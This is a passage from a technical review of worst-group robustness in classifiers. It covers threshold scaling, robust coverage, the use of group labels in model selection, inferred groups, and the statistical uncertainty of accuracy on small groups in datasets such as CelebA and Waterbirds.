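If two groups that share a label both have low accuracy and the gap between them is small, class imbalance or a difficult core feature is a more likely cause of the low accuracy than heavy reliance on the attribute. Even a large gap can have causes other than reliance. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a direct test for shortcuts in medical models that involves training a model on several tasks at once. They applied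 it to radiology and dermatology and found cases in which a model performed differently across patient groups but a shortcut was not the cause.

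## How far can moving the decision threshold raise worst-group accuracy?

Class imbalance shifts a classifier's decision boundary, and researchers can shift it back after training without changing the network's weights. Seo and Han do this with *class-specific scaling*, which multiplies the network's score for each class by a constant. They measure how much this scaling can raise the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary ERM network.

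### One constant per class

The method needs a trained network and a validation set with group labels.

1. Run the network on the validation images and store its score for every class.
2. Multiply each class's scores by a constant, predict the class with the highest product, and calculate the target metric, such as worst-group accuracy.
3. Repeat this for a wide range of constants and keep the ones that give the best result.
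4. Use the same constants on the test images.

If $\hat y_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $s_c$ is its constant, the prediction is

$$\arg\max_c\; s_c\,\hat y_c.$$

With many classes, there are too many combinations of constants to try, so Seo and Han find the best constant for one class, keep it, and move on to the next. The search takes a few seconds.

With two classes, only the ratio of the constants matters, and scaling is the same as moving a threshold. Suppose the scores are probabilities, $p$ for "blond" and $1-p$ for "not blond". The scaled prediction is "blond" when $s_1p>s_0(1-p)$, which means

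$$p>\frac{s_0}{s_0+s_1}.$$

Equal constants give the usual threshold of 0.5. Tripling the score for "blond" lowers the threshold to 0.25, so the prediction for a portrait with $p=0.3$ changes from "not blond" to "blond".

Class-prior adjustment, an older way of choosing the constants, uses only the class frequencies. It divides each probability by that class's share of the training data. This cancels the factor $P(y)$ in the three-factor formula of Yang and colleagues, so the model predicts as if all classes were equally common. In neural networks, it usually takes the form of logit adjustment, which subtracts $\log P(y)$ from each class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). With two classes, the new threshold for predicting a class equals that class's share of the training data, which is 14.9% for "blond" in CelebA and 23.2% for "waterbird" in Waterbirds.

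Class-specific scaling has the same form, but it uses the constants that score best on the target metric. It can therefore move the threshold further than the class frequencies justify, to offset some of the errors that the spurious attribute causes.

### Large gains on CelebA, small ones on Waterbirds

Seo and Han applied scaling to ERM and to several corrections, and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The groups in CivilComments come from eight attributes, such as mentions of a religion or ethnicity. FMoW contains satellite images with 65 classes and five attribute groups.

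| Dataset | Network | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 34.5% | 82.8% | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121 | 34.5% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 36.0% |

Moving the threshold closed about nine tenths of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on CelebA, but less than half of it on Waterbirds. Without scaling, Group DRO leads by 53.9 points on CelebA and 11.7 on Waterbirds. With scaling applied to both methods, its lead is about the same on the two datasets, at 6.9 and 7.5 points.

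The group counts may explain why moving the threshold helped so much more on CelebA. For an ideal classifier, class frequency and gender together push blond men towards the wrong answer by 3.9 in log-odds. Gender is also misleading for non-blond women, but their class is so common that the combined push is 1.1 towards the right answer. Lowering the threshold for "blond" shifts both groups towards "blond" by the same amount, which helps blond men and hurts non-blond women. At the best compromise, each group faces a push of 1.4 towards the wrong answer. On Waterbirds, both minority groups start with a push towards the wrong answer, 4.1 for waterbirds on land and 1.7 for landbirds on water, so the best compromise still leaves each with 2.9.

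The class term cancels out of this compromise, leaving the mean of the two attribute terms. No single threshold can bring the larger of the two pushes below that mean. Real networks are not ideal classifiers, and the birds in one group may be harder to recognise than those in another, so the calculation explains the direction of the difference better than its size.

Scaling needs little data because, with two classes, it involves choosing only one number. With half or a tenth of the CelebA validation set, ERM's worst-group accuracy after scaling stayed between 82% and 84%. With 1% of the set, it was still 79.2%, but the standard deviation over runs rose to 10.3 points. One percent is about 199 portraits, and only about two of them show blond men if that group is as rare there as in the training set.

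### Two accuracies from two thresholds

In their main results, Seo and Han report a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% and an average accuracy of 95.8% for scaled ERM on CelebA. No single classifier achieved both, because they chose the constants separately for each metric. The first figure comes from a threshold that favours the worst group and the second from one that favours the average.

The supplementary tables report worst-group and average accuracy at the same threshold. With the threshold chosen for worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 82.1% on the worst group and 92.2% on average. It reached 95.8% on average but only 45.0% on the worst group when the threshold was chosen for average accuracy.

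Unscaled Group DRO reached 88.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.2% average accuracy with one threshold, so it beat the ERM classifier with 82.1% and 92.2% on both metrics. Comparing it with scaled ERM's 82.8% and 95.8% would wrongly suggest that scaled ERM gives up 5.6 points on the worst group and gains 2.6 points on average, because those two figures come from different classifiers.

### A higher worst-group accuracy with the same reliance

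A small example shows what a new threshold does to a model's use of the attribute. Let the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each be $1$ or $-1$, and let the model's score be

$$y+0.5a+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts the positive label when the score exceeds a threshold. In the test data, 15% of the labels are positive, about the share of blond people in CelebA, and both attribute values are equally common with each label.

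| Group | Mean score | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Accuracy, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $a=1$ | 1.5 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Positive, $a=-1$ | 0.5 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Negative, $a=1$ | −0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Negative, $a=-1$ | −1.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts the rare positive label too seldom and misses half of the positive examples with $a=-1$. Moving the threshold to 0 raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 84% and average-group accuracy from 86.4% to 92.0%. Raw accuracy falls from 95.1% to 92.0%, because most test examples are negative and the model now gets more of them wrong.

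Changing the attribute $a$ from $-1$ to $1$ still adds 1 to every score, whatever the threshold. But the flip rate depends on the threshold, because a prediction flips only if the threshold lies between the scores for $a=-1$ and $a=1$, which happens when $y+\varepsilon$ is within 0.5 of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this range runs from 0 to 1. It contains almost half of the positive examples, which are centred on 1, but hardly any negative ones, which are centred on −1. At a threshold of 0, the range runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is equally far from both centres.

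| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, positive examples | 47.7% | 15.7% |
| Flip rate, negative examples | 2.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall flip rate | 9.1% | 15.7% |

Moving the threshold raises worst-group accuracy by 34 points, but it also raises the flip rate, the share of predictions that depend on the attribute, by almost three quarters. The rise in the flip rate comes from the negative examples, which make up 85% of the data. If more than about 30% of the labels were positive, the same move would lower the overall flip rate. Anyone who reports a flip rate after moving a threshold should therefore give it separately for each label.

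A single threshold for all examples can't raise worst-group accuracy above 84% here, because moving it in either direction from 0 lowers accuracy for one of the two middle groups. If the attribute had no weight in the score, worst-group accuracy at a threshold of 0 would be 97.7%. So changing the shared threshold can't undo all the harm the attribute does.

### Thresholds that vary between images

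Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, proposed a threshold correction with a threshold that can depend on the attribute. They had noticed that an ERM network's scores shift consistently from one subgroup to another. If the scores for images on land are all slightly lower, a lower threshold for those images compensates. Like Seo and Han, they chose the thresholds on a validation set.

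They concluded that correcting an ERM model after training, by moving its decision threshold or retraining its last layer, is competitive with changing the training itself. After such a correction, larger networks could also have lower error on the worst subgroup. This suggests that part of the harm earlier researchers had attributed to large networks came from the final decision rather than from what the networks had learned.

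In the Gaussian example, setting the threshold to 0.5 for $a=1$ and −0.5 for $a=-1$ exactly cancels the attribute's effect on predictions and raises worst-group accuracy to 97.7%. The network still adds $0.5a$ to every score, so the correction ends reliance on the attribute only if the model's output is taken to be the prediction rather than the score.

The method requires the attribute's value, or an estimate of it, for each new image. Seo and Han also tested a version of scaling that estimates the attribute, which raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 88.5%. They acknowledge that scaling doesn't make a network learn a debiased representation.

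Their *instance-wise* scaling uses no explicit estimate. It sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's internal features, chooses constants for each cluster, and gives every test image the constants of the nearest cluster. This raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 82.8% and 81.6% for ordinary scaling. The extra gain was larger on Waterbirds, where a single threshold had helped little. We would expect this if the clusters partly separated land from water backgrounds, because the constants would then work like attribute-dependent thresholds. With only 1% of the validation data, instance-wise scaling reached 60.4% on CelebA, much worse than ordinary scaling, because it has to choose constants for every cluster.

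Attribute-dependent thresholds can also create reliance on the spurious attribute. Suppose a network ignores the background, but waterbirds on land are harder to recognise because the photographs show them from behind. Lowering the waterbird threshold for images on land would classify more of these birds correctly and could raise worst-group accuracy. But the background would then decide borderline cases. Pasting the birds onto other backgrounds would reveal this, provided that the test includes the choice of threshold as well as the network.

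### Robust coverage

Each threshold gives one pair of average and worst-group accuracy. To compare methods over all thresholds, Seo and Han define *robust coverage*. For every required average accuracy $c$, they look for the constants that meet the requirement and give the highest worst-group accuracy. Robust coverage is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\int_0^1\max_s\{\,A_{\text{worst}}(s)\;:\;A_{\text{avg}}(s)\ge c\,\}\,dc,$$

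where $A_{\text{worst}}(s)$ and $A_{\text{avg}}(s)$ are the two accuracies with constants $s$. In practice they add up 1,000 narrow slices. Where no constants reach the required average, the slice counts as zero.

In the Gaussian example, the best worst-group accuracy is 84.1%, at an average accuracy of 92.0%. The curve is flat at 84.1% up to $c=0.92$, which contributes an area of $0.841\times0.920\approx0.774$. Beyond that point, average accuracy can rise another 3.2 points, but only by lowering worst-group accuracy. This adds about 0.025, for a robust coverage of 80%. As intended, the coverage is the same whether the model started with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.

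The next table compares the methods on CelebA. "Group labels" refers only to group labels for the training set, because scaling uses the validation set's group labels in every row.

| Method | Group labels | Worst group, unscaled | Worst group, scaled | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 34.5% | 82.8% | 83.0 |
| Class reweighting | No | 70.6% | 82.7% | 82.9 |
| Class subsampling | No | 65.7% | 80.8% | 81.5 |
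| Learning from Failure | No | 55.6% | 78.7% | 74.1 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.1% | 82.9% | 77.3 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 88.6% | 90.0% | 86.9 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 87.8% | 88.3% | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.4% | 89.7% | 87.3 |

Without scaling, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy 40.6 points higher than ERM's. With scaling, its lead shrinks to 0.1 points, and its robust coverage is almost 6 points lower than ERM's because its average accuracy is lower. Scaling also moves Learning from Failure from well ahead of ERM to behind it. With scaling, class reweighting is level with ERM on both measures. Seo and Han explain that reweighting the classes during training selects one point on ERM's existing trade-off curve.

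These results are strong evidence that worst-group accuracy on CelebA can improve this much without the network relying any less on the spurious feature. They don't prove that Just Train Twice only moved the threshold, since a network can reach the same accuracy in other ways. But an experimenter who compares a correction with unscaled ERM cannot tell whether the correction reduced reliance or only moved the threshold.

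*Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, made the stronger claim that the gains of existing approaches "mainly come from trade-offs" with average accuracy. The CelebA table supports this claim for the corrections that train without group labels, but less so for the group-supervised methods. Group DRO's coverage on CelebA is 87.3, which is 4.3 points above ERM's, and the difference is several times larger than the standard deviation of either figure. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's coverage is 83.4 and ERM's is 76.1. Group DRO therefore reached combinations of accuracies that no single threshold could produce from the ERM network.

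Group labels in training don't guarantee a large advantage. On CelebA, group subsampling has almost the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO before scaling, but its coverage is only 0.6 points above ERM's. Discarding most of the images lowered its average accuracy. On Waterbirds, its coverage is 80.6, compared with 83.7 for group reweighting.

The absolute values of robust coverage call for some caution. The curve can't be higher than the best worst-group accuracy, and it drops to zero beyond the best average accuracy, so the area under it can't exceed the product of the two. For scaled ERM on CelebA, that product is $0.828\times0.958\approx79.3\%$, which is less than the reported 83.0%. Seo and Han probably calculated coverage with the constants that worked best on the evaluated data, instead of constants chosen beforehand on validation data. If so, the coverage figures are somewhat too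 high for every method. One of their supplementary tables also gives different coverage values without explanation.

Higher coverage has more than one possible cause, too. The Gaussian example allows us to change the weight on the attribute and the noise separately:

| Weight on the attribute | Standard deviation of the noise | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 96% |
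| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97% |

Ending all use of the attribute has nearly the same effect as halving the noise. In the last row, the attribute still changes every score by 1, but the model recognises the core feature so well that this seldom matters. Group DRO's extra 4.3 points could come from either cause or both. Robust coverage removes the threshold from the comparison but doesn't distinguish between these causes.

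### The cost in precision

A lower threshold for a rare class also produces more false alarms. In 1,000 test examples from the Gaussian model, 150 are positive:

| Model | Threshold | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.5 | 111 | 10 | 92.0% | 50.0% |
| Uses the attribute | 0 | 138 | 68 | 67.0% | 84.1% |
| Ignores the attribute | 0.2 | 142 | 7 | 95.3% | 94.5% |

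The new threshold finds 27 more positive examples at the price of 58 more false alarms.

This exchange probably contributes to the strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst precision in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. They call this "accuracy on the inverse line" because earlier studies found that worst-group and average accuracy rise together. They consider it alarming for medical uses such as reading chest X-rays, where a model chosen for its worst-group accuracy may produce many false positives.

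The benchmark's set-up makes a shifted boundary a likely cause. Unless they state otherwise, Yang and colleagues report results without attribute labels, and in that setting methods that normally use groups use classes instead. Group DRO then gives extra weight to the class with the highest loss. On CheXpert its worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, almost the same as class resampling's. Many of the other methods rebalance the classes explicitly. Models that differ mainly in how readily they predict the rare class will fall along a downward slope, with precision falling as recall rises.

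The model that ignores the attribute, in the last row of the table, has both higher precision and higher worst-group accuracy than the original, so the trade-off that Yang and colleagues describe as intrinsic doesn't apply to every correction. This model makes fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A moved threshold is therefore a likely explanation when a correction raises worst-group accuracy and precision for the rare class falls steeply. If both rise, lowering the threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

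## Where are group labels needed, and what if they are missing or wrong?

Group labels can serve three purposes in an experiment. Corrections such as Group DRO use them in training. Researchers also use them for selection, which means choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and when to stop training, and for scoring, which means calculating worst-group accuracy on the test set. Class-specific scaling leaves the network unchanged, but it still needs group labels because researchers choose its constants by worst-group accuracy on validation images.

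When researchers say a method needs no group labels, they usually mean that it needs none in training. For Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues still used a validation set with group labels to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* states that all the methods it compares use group information for selection, including those that train without it. Computing worst-group accuracy always requires group labels because it is the lowest accuracy across groups.

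Published tables don't always distinguish these purposes. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Just Train Twice as using no group labels in training or validation, and gives its worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same two figures and states that they depend on the validation set's group labels. Garg and colleagues mark both Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining as using validation group labels, but Just Train Twice uses them only for model selection, while last-layer retraining fits its new layer to them.

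### How much selection depends on group labels

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much group labels help in training and in model selection, and tested whether elaborate corrections do better than simple balancing. On four datasets, they compared ERM, Just Train Twice and Group DRO with four baselines that balance either the classes or the groups by subsampling or resampling.

For each method and dataset they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained with each combination five times, which makes 7,000 training runs. They then kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column of the table gives the mean when they selected by average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels. (It is calculated from the losses they report.)

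| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, selected without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class resampling | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
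| Group resampling | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

When group labels were available for model selection, simple balancing did about as well as the elaborate methods. Class resampling was 2.1 points ahead of Just Train Twice on average, and group subsampling was 1.7 points behind Group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the negation words help with only a small part of the data, so discarding most of the examples does more harm than good. Group subsampling was also much faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39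 for Group DRO and 74 for Just Train Twice.

Selecting models without group labels lowered mean worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points (group subsampling) to 24.4 points (class subsampling). Just Train Twice went from slightly ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind. Group DRO scored 65.6% when selected this way, even though it had a group label for every training example. ERM scored 73.5% with group labels used only for selection, which on CelebA requires labelling about 20,000 validation images instead of 163,000 training images.

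In the training curves, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined for both kinds of resampling and for Group DRO. That seems to be why selection matters so much. Average accuracy gives little weight to a small group, so selecting by it can miss the peak. Group subsampling was more stable over long training, which probably explains why it lost the least.

### Selection by worst-class accuracy

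Idrissi and colleagues tried only average accuracy as a substitute for group labels. Yang and colleagues tried several criteria that need only class labels, using each to decide when to stop training. The most successful was worst-class accuracy, the lower of the two class accuracies in a two-class task. The table gives the loss in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an oracle that always picks the best stopping point.

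| Dataset | Selected by worst-class accuracy | Selected by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 15.0 |

The two papers agree that selecting models by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy, which fell by 15.0 points here and by a mean of 16.5 points over the seven methods of Idrissi and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues conclude that selection may not need group labels if the criterion is good. Across their whole benchmark, selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average.

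The choice of datasets favours this conclusion. By Yang and colleagues' classification, only CelebA and MetaShift (cat and dog photographs) contain a spurious correlation. MetaShift has no class imbalance, and the new criterion helped by just 0.4 points there. It helped most on CheXpert and MIMICNotes (clinical notes used to predict deaths), where one class is much rarer than the other. We would expect this, since worst-class accuracy shows when a model does badly on the rare class but not how it does on the groups within a class.

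CelebA had the largest remaining loss. About 94% of its blond people are women, so accuracy on the blond class depends almost entirely on accuracy on blond women. Suppose two stopping points give the following results, with accuracy on non-blond people above 90% at both.

| | Earlier stop | Later stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 86% | 90% |
| Blond men | 75% | 50% |
| Blond class | 85.4% | 87.7% |

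Worst-class accuracy favours the later stop, although worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower there.

In Waterbirds, half the validation images of each kind of bird have the unusual background, so class accuracy gives both groups equal weight. This makes selection easier than it would be on data collected in the same way as the training set. Delzer and Bender criticize earlier evaluations for validating on sets with plenty of minority examples. They kept the strong correlation in their own validation data, and found that the shortage of minority examples made selection unreliable even for methods with correct group labels. (A handful of examples gives a very noisy accuracy.)

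### Why ERM's accuracy on CelebA varies from 34.5% to 79.7%

Differences in tuning and selection also affect the baseline that researchers compare a correction against. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA in four papers that use the same task and groups.

| Results in | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and Han | 34.5% | 75.1% | 88.4% |
| Nam and colleagues | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.5% |
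| Yang and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.3% | 68.3% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 75.6% | 86.9% |

Nam and colleagues copied the first two figures in their row from Liu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues ran Group DRO without group labels, using classes instead. In the other three papers, Group DRO's results are within 1.6 points of one another, while ERM's vary by 45 points.

One difference is that Seo and Han used ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 that Idrissi and colleagues used. This can't be the main cause, because Sagawa and colleagues also used ResNet-50 in 2019 and measured only 41.1% for ERM.

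Tuning matters more. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters, and Yang and colleagues tried 16. On CelebA, the five best combinations for ERM all used the same fairly strong weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps the network's weights small. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, ERM's mean over the four datasets fell by 9.4 points.

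The three papers also selected their models differently. Idrissi and colleagues chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and Yang and colleagues chose the one with the highest worst-class accuracy. Seo and Han used the version of robust coverage based on average-group accuracy. Coverage takes every decision threshold into account, so selecting by it can lead to a network whose default threshold is badly placed. This probably contributed to the 34.5%, since moving the threshold raised the same networks' result to 82.8%.

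The apparent benefit of a correction varies widely between papers. Just Train Twice beats ERM by 40.6 points in Seo and Han's experiments, but loses to it by 4.1 points in Idrissi and colleagues' and by 9.3 in Yang and colleagues'. To attribute a gain to the correction, researchers have to give ERM the same network, number of tuning trials, selection criterion and access to group labels. A baseline copied from an older paper rarely meets these conditions. Garg and colleagues, for example, tuned their own method with 50 to 100 trials per dataset and compared it on CelebA with a published ERM figure of 40.3%. Their method scored 86.1%, but part of the 45.8-point difference may come from the tuning.

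### Inferring groups from a model's errors

Where nobody has labelled the groups, researchers can try to infer them from a model's mistakes, from clusters in its features or from a small labelled sample. (*ExMap* clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the model.)

Garg and colleagues' method, the neural classification tree, relies on mistakes. It assumes that a briefly trained network learns the spurious attribute first, so that its errors are mostly minority examples. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

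1. Train a network for one pass through the data to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds.
2. Put the images of each class that the network classified correctly in an "easy" group and the others in a "hard" group. This makes four groups.
3. Train the network further to predict which of the four groups an image belongs to, with a separate output for each group.
4. If it helps, split every group again in the same way, making eight.
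5. For a new image, find the output with the highest score and predict the class to which its group belongs.

Let $\rho$ be the share of training images in which the background matches the bird, and $\epsilon$ the share on which the first network's prediction departs from the background. Assuming that $\epsilon$ is the same for matching and non-matching images, the share of minority images among the errors is

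$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this share is 72%, compared with 5% in the whole training set. But if the first network's predictions didn't match the background on 10% of the images, the share would drop to 32%. The method therefore works best when the first network relies almost completely on the shortcut.

On test images, the hard landbird output captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard blond output captured 73.3% of the blond men. Even so, these outputs may also contain images from other groups. The easy landbird output kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land, so up to 7.7% of them could have gone to the hard one. At the training set's proportions, the hard landbird output would contain 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 landbirds on land. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that when one group is very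 large, even a small fraction of it sent to the wrong output can outnumber the real minority.

They also use the inferred groups for selection. To compute their *pseudo-worst-group accuracy*, they group validation images by the highest-scoring output and take the lowest accuracy of any group. Since that output also determines the predicted class, all images in a group have the same prediction. The criterion is therefore a worst-case precision, whereas true worst-group accuracy is a worst-case recall.

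The two nevertheless tended to rise and fall together during training. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank all stopping points in the same order, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.43 on a digit dataset in which the minority was already easy to learn. This supports using the criterion to decide when to stop training. The support is weaker for comparing hyperparameters, which Garg and colleagues also use it for, because two numbers can improve together over one training run and still rank models from different runs differently.

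Without group labels in training or selection, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues cite published Group DRO figures of 90.7% and 89.3%.

### Clusters and small labelled samples

GEORGE, one of the methods in Garg and colleagues' comparison, clusters the features of an ERM network, trains Group DRO with the clusters as groups, and selects the model with the highest validation accuracy on its worst cluster. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.2% on Waterbirds but only 53.7% on CelebA.

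Li and colleagues use distances instead. They average a network's features over each class to find the class's centre, and treat an image as a minority example if it is closer to another class's centre than to its own. In their theoretical model, the core coordinate of an image equals its label $y=\pm1$, and the spurious coordinate is $Ba$, where the attribute $a=\pm1$ matches the label with probability $\rho$. An image with a misleading attribute is then closer to the wrong centre exactly when

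$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

If the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, the spurious coordinate has to be only about 1.05 times as large as the core coordinate, but at 60% it has to be 2.24 times as large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases.

On Waterbirds, the correction using inferred groups reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ERM. Replacing the inferred groups with randomly chosen images in one step of the method lowered accuracy to 74.0%, so the inferred groups contained useful information about the background.

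Spread Spurious Attribute, the method of Nam and colleagues, starts from a small sample with group labels. It trains a network to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender, and adds unlabelled images to the network's training set when the network is confident about them, using its predictions as labels. A single confidence threshold would admit mostly majority-group examples, so the method sets a separate threshold for each group to admit similar numbers from each. Group DRO then trains on the predicted attributes as if they were correct.

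Worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with the full CelebA validation set as the labelled sample and 86.7% with 5% of that set. The lower figure was only 1.8 points below the result for Group DRO with true labels for every training image. The 5% sample contained 993 portraits, including eight of blond men.

### How wrong labels can hide a failing group

The predicted genders behind that 86.7% were far from perfect. They were correct for 92.7% of blond women and 75.7% of blond men. If these rates applied to the whole CelebA training set, the blond people would divide as follows:

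| | Blond women | Blond men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted female | 21,210 | 337 | 21,547 |
| Predicted male | 1,670 | 1,050 | 2,720 |

Only 39% of the people in the inferred group of blond men would be men. The method recognizes most of the men, but there are so many more blond women that the 7.3% it misclassifies as men outnumber the actual men.

Such a group can still be useful for training. Men make up 5.7% of all blond people, but their share of the inferred group is almost seven times as high, so extra weight on this group goes disproportionately to blond men. The same mixture can be badly misleading when used for model selection or scoring. Suppose two hair-colour classifiers both do well on non-blond people, and their errors are unrelated to the errors in predicted gender.

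| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, blond women | 90% | 75% |
| True accuracy, blond men | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy, predicted female | 89.4% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy, predicted male | 74.6% | 73.1% |

Model A misclassifies half of the blond men, but its lowest accuracy on any inferred group is 74.6%. Someone who used the inferred groups to select a model would choose model A over model B, even though model B's true worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher.

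When errors in the inferred group labels are unrelated to the classifier's errors, each inferred group's accuracy is a weighted mean of true group accuracies. The lowest inferred accuracy can then be higher than the true worst-group accuracy, but not lower, except by chance. If the errors are related, it can be too high or too low. The gender predictor might label short-haired blond women as men, and the hair classifier might also do badly on short hair. The inferred group of blond men would then include the women the hair classifier most often gets wrong, and its accuracy could be lower than the true accuracy for either blond men or blond women. Groups made from a model's own errors are an extreme case, since that model's accuracy on its error set is 0% by definition.

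If the error rates of the predicted labels are known and unrelated to the classifier's errors, the true accuracies can be recovered. For model A, the two inferred accuracies give two equations:

$$0.386\,A_{\text{men}}+0.614\,A_{\text{women}}=0.746,$$

$$0.016\,A_{\text{men}}+0.984\,A_{\text{women}}=0.894.$$

Solving them gives about 50% for the men and 90% for the women. But estimating the error rates requires correct labels for some blond men, and the eight in the small sample would give only a rough estimate.

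## How uncertain is worst-group accuracy when the smallest group is small?

Even with perfect labels, accuracy on a small group is only an estimate, because a different sample from that group would give a different score. CelebA has 180 blond men among its 19,962 test images and 182 among its 19,867 validation images. Waterbirds has 642 waterbirds on land in the test set and 133 in the validation set. *RealPatch* (2022) and Rudner and colleagues both give these four counts.

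### The standard error of a group accuracy

If a model classifies a share $p$ of all possible images from a group correctly, and the test set contains $n$ independently drawn images from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The table uses a true accuracy of 88%.

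| Group | Images | Standard error, points | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, test | 180 | 2.4 | ±4.7 |
| Blond men, validation | 182 | 2.4 | ±4.7 |
| Waterbirds on land, test | 642 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| Waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| Non-blond women, test | 9,767 | 0.3 | ±0.6 |

Each portrait of a blond man is worth 0.56 points, so a one-point lead on this group comes down to about two portraits.

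The formula fails for very small groups and for accuracies close to 100%. If a model classifies all six images in a group correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, but an exact 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. In a group of two images, like the minority groups in Delzer and Bender's validation data, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two models have accuracies near 88% and differ by $d$. If each is tested on its own sample, the number of images needed per model is

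$$n\approx\frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a 2-point difference requires about 4,100 images per model, but all of CelebA, including the training set, contains only 1,749 images of blond men. With 180 images per model, the smallest difference detectable with this power is 9.6 points, and with 642 it is 5.1.

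Researchers normally test both models on the same images, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose the results for the 180 blond men are:

| | Model B correct | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A correct | 151 | 2 |
| Model A wrong | 11 | 16 |

Model A scores 85% and model B 90% on the same images. A test that treated these as results from separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.15. *McNemar's test* uses only the 13 images on which exactly one model is right, and model B is right on 11 of them. If the models were equally accurate, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur only 2.2% of the time.

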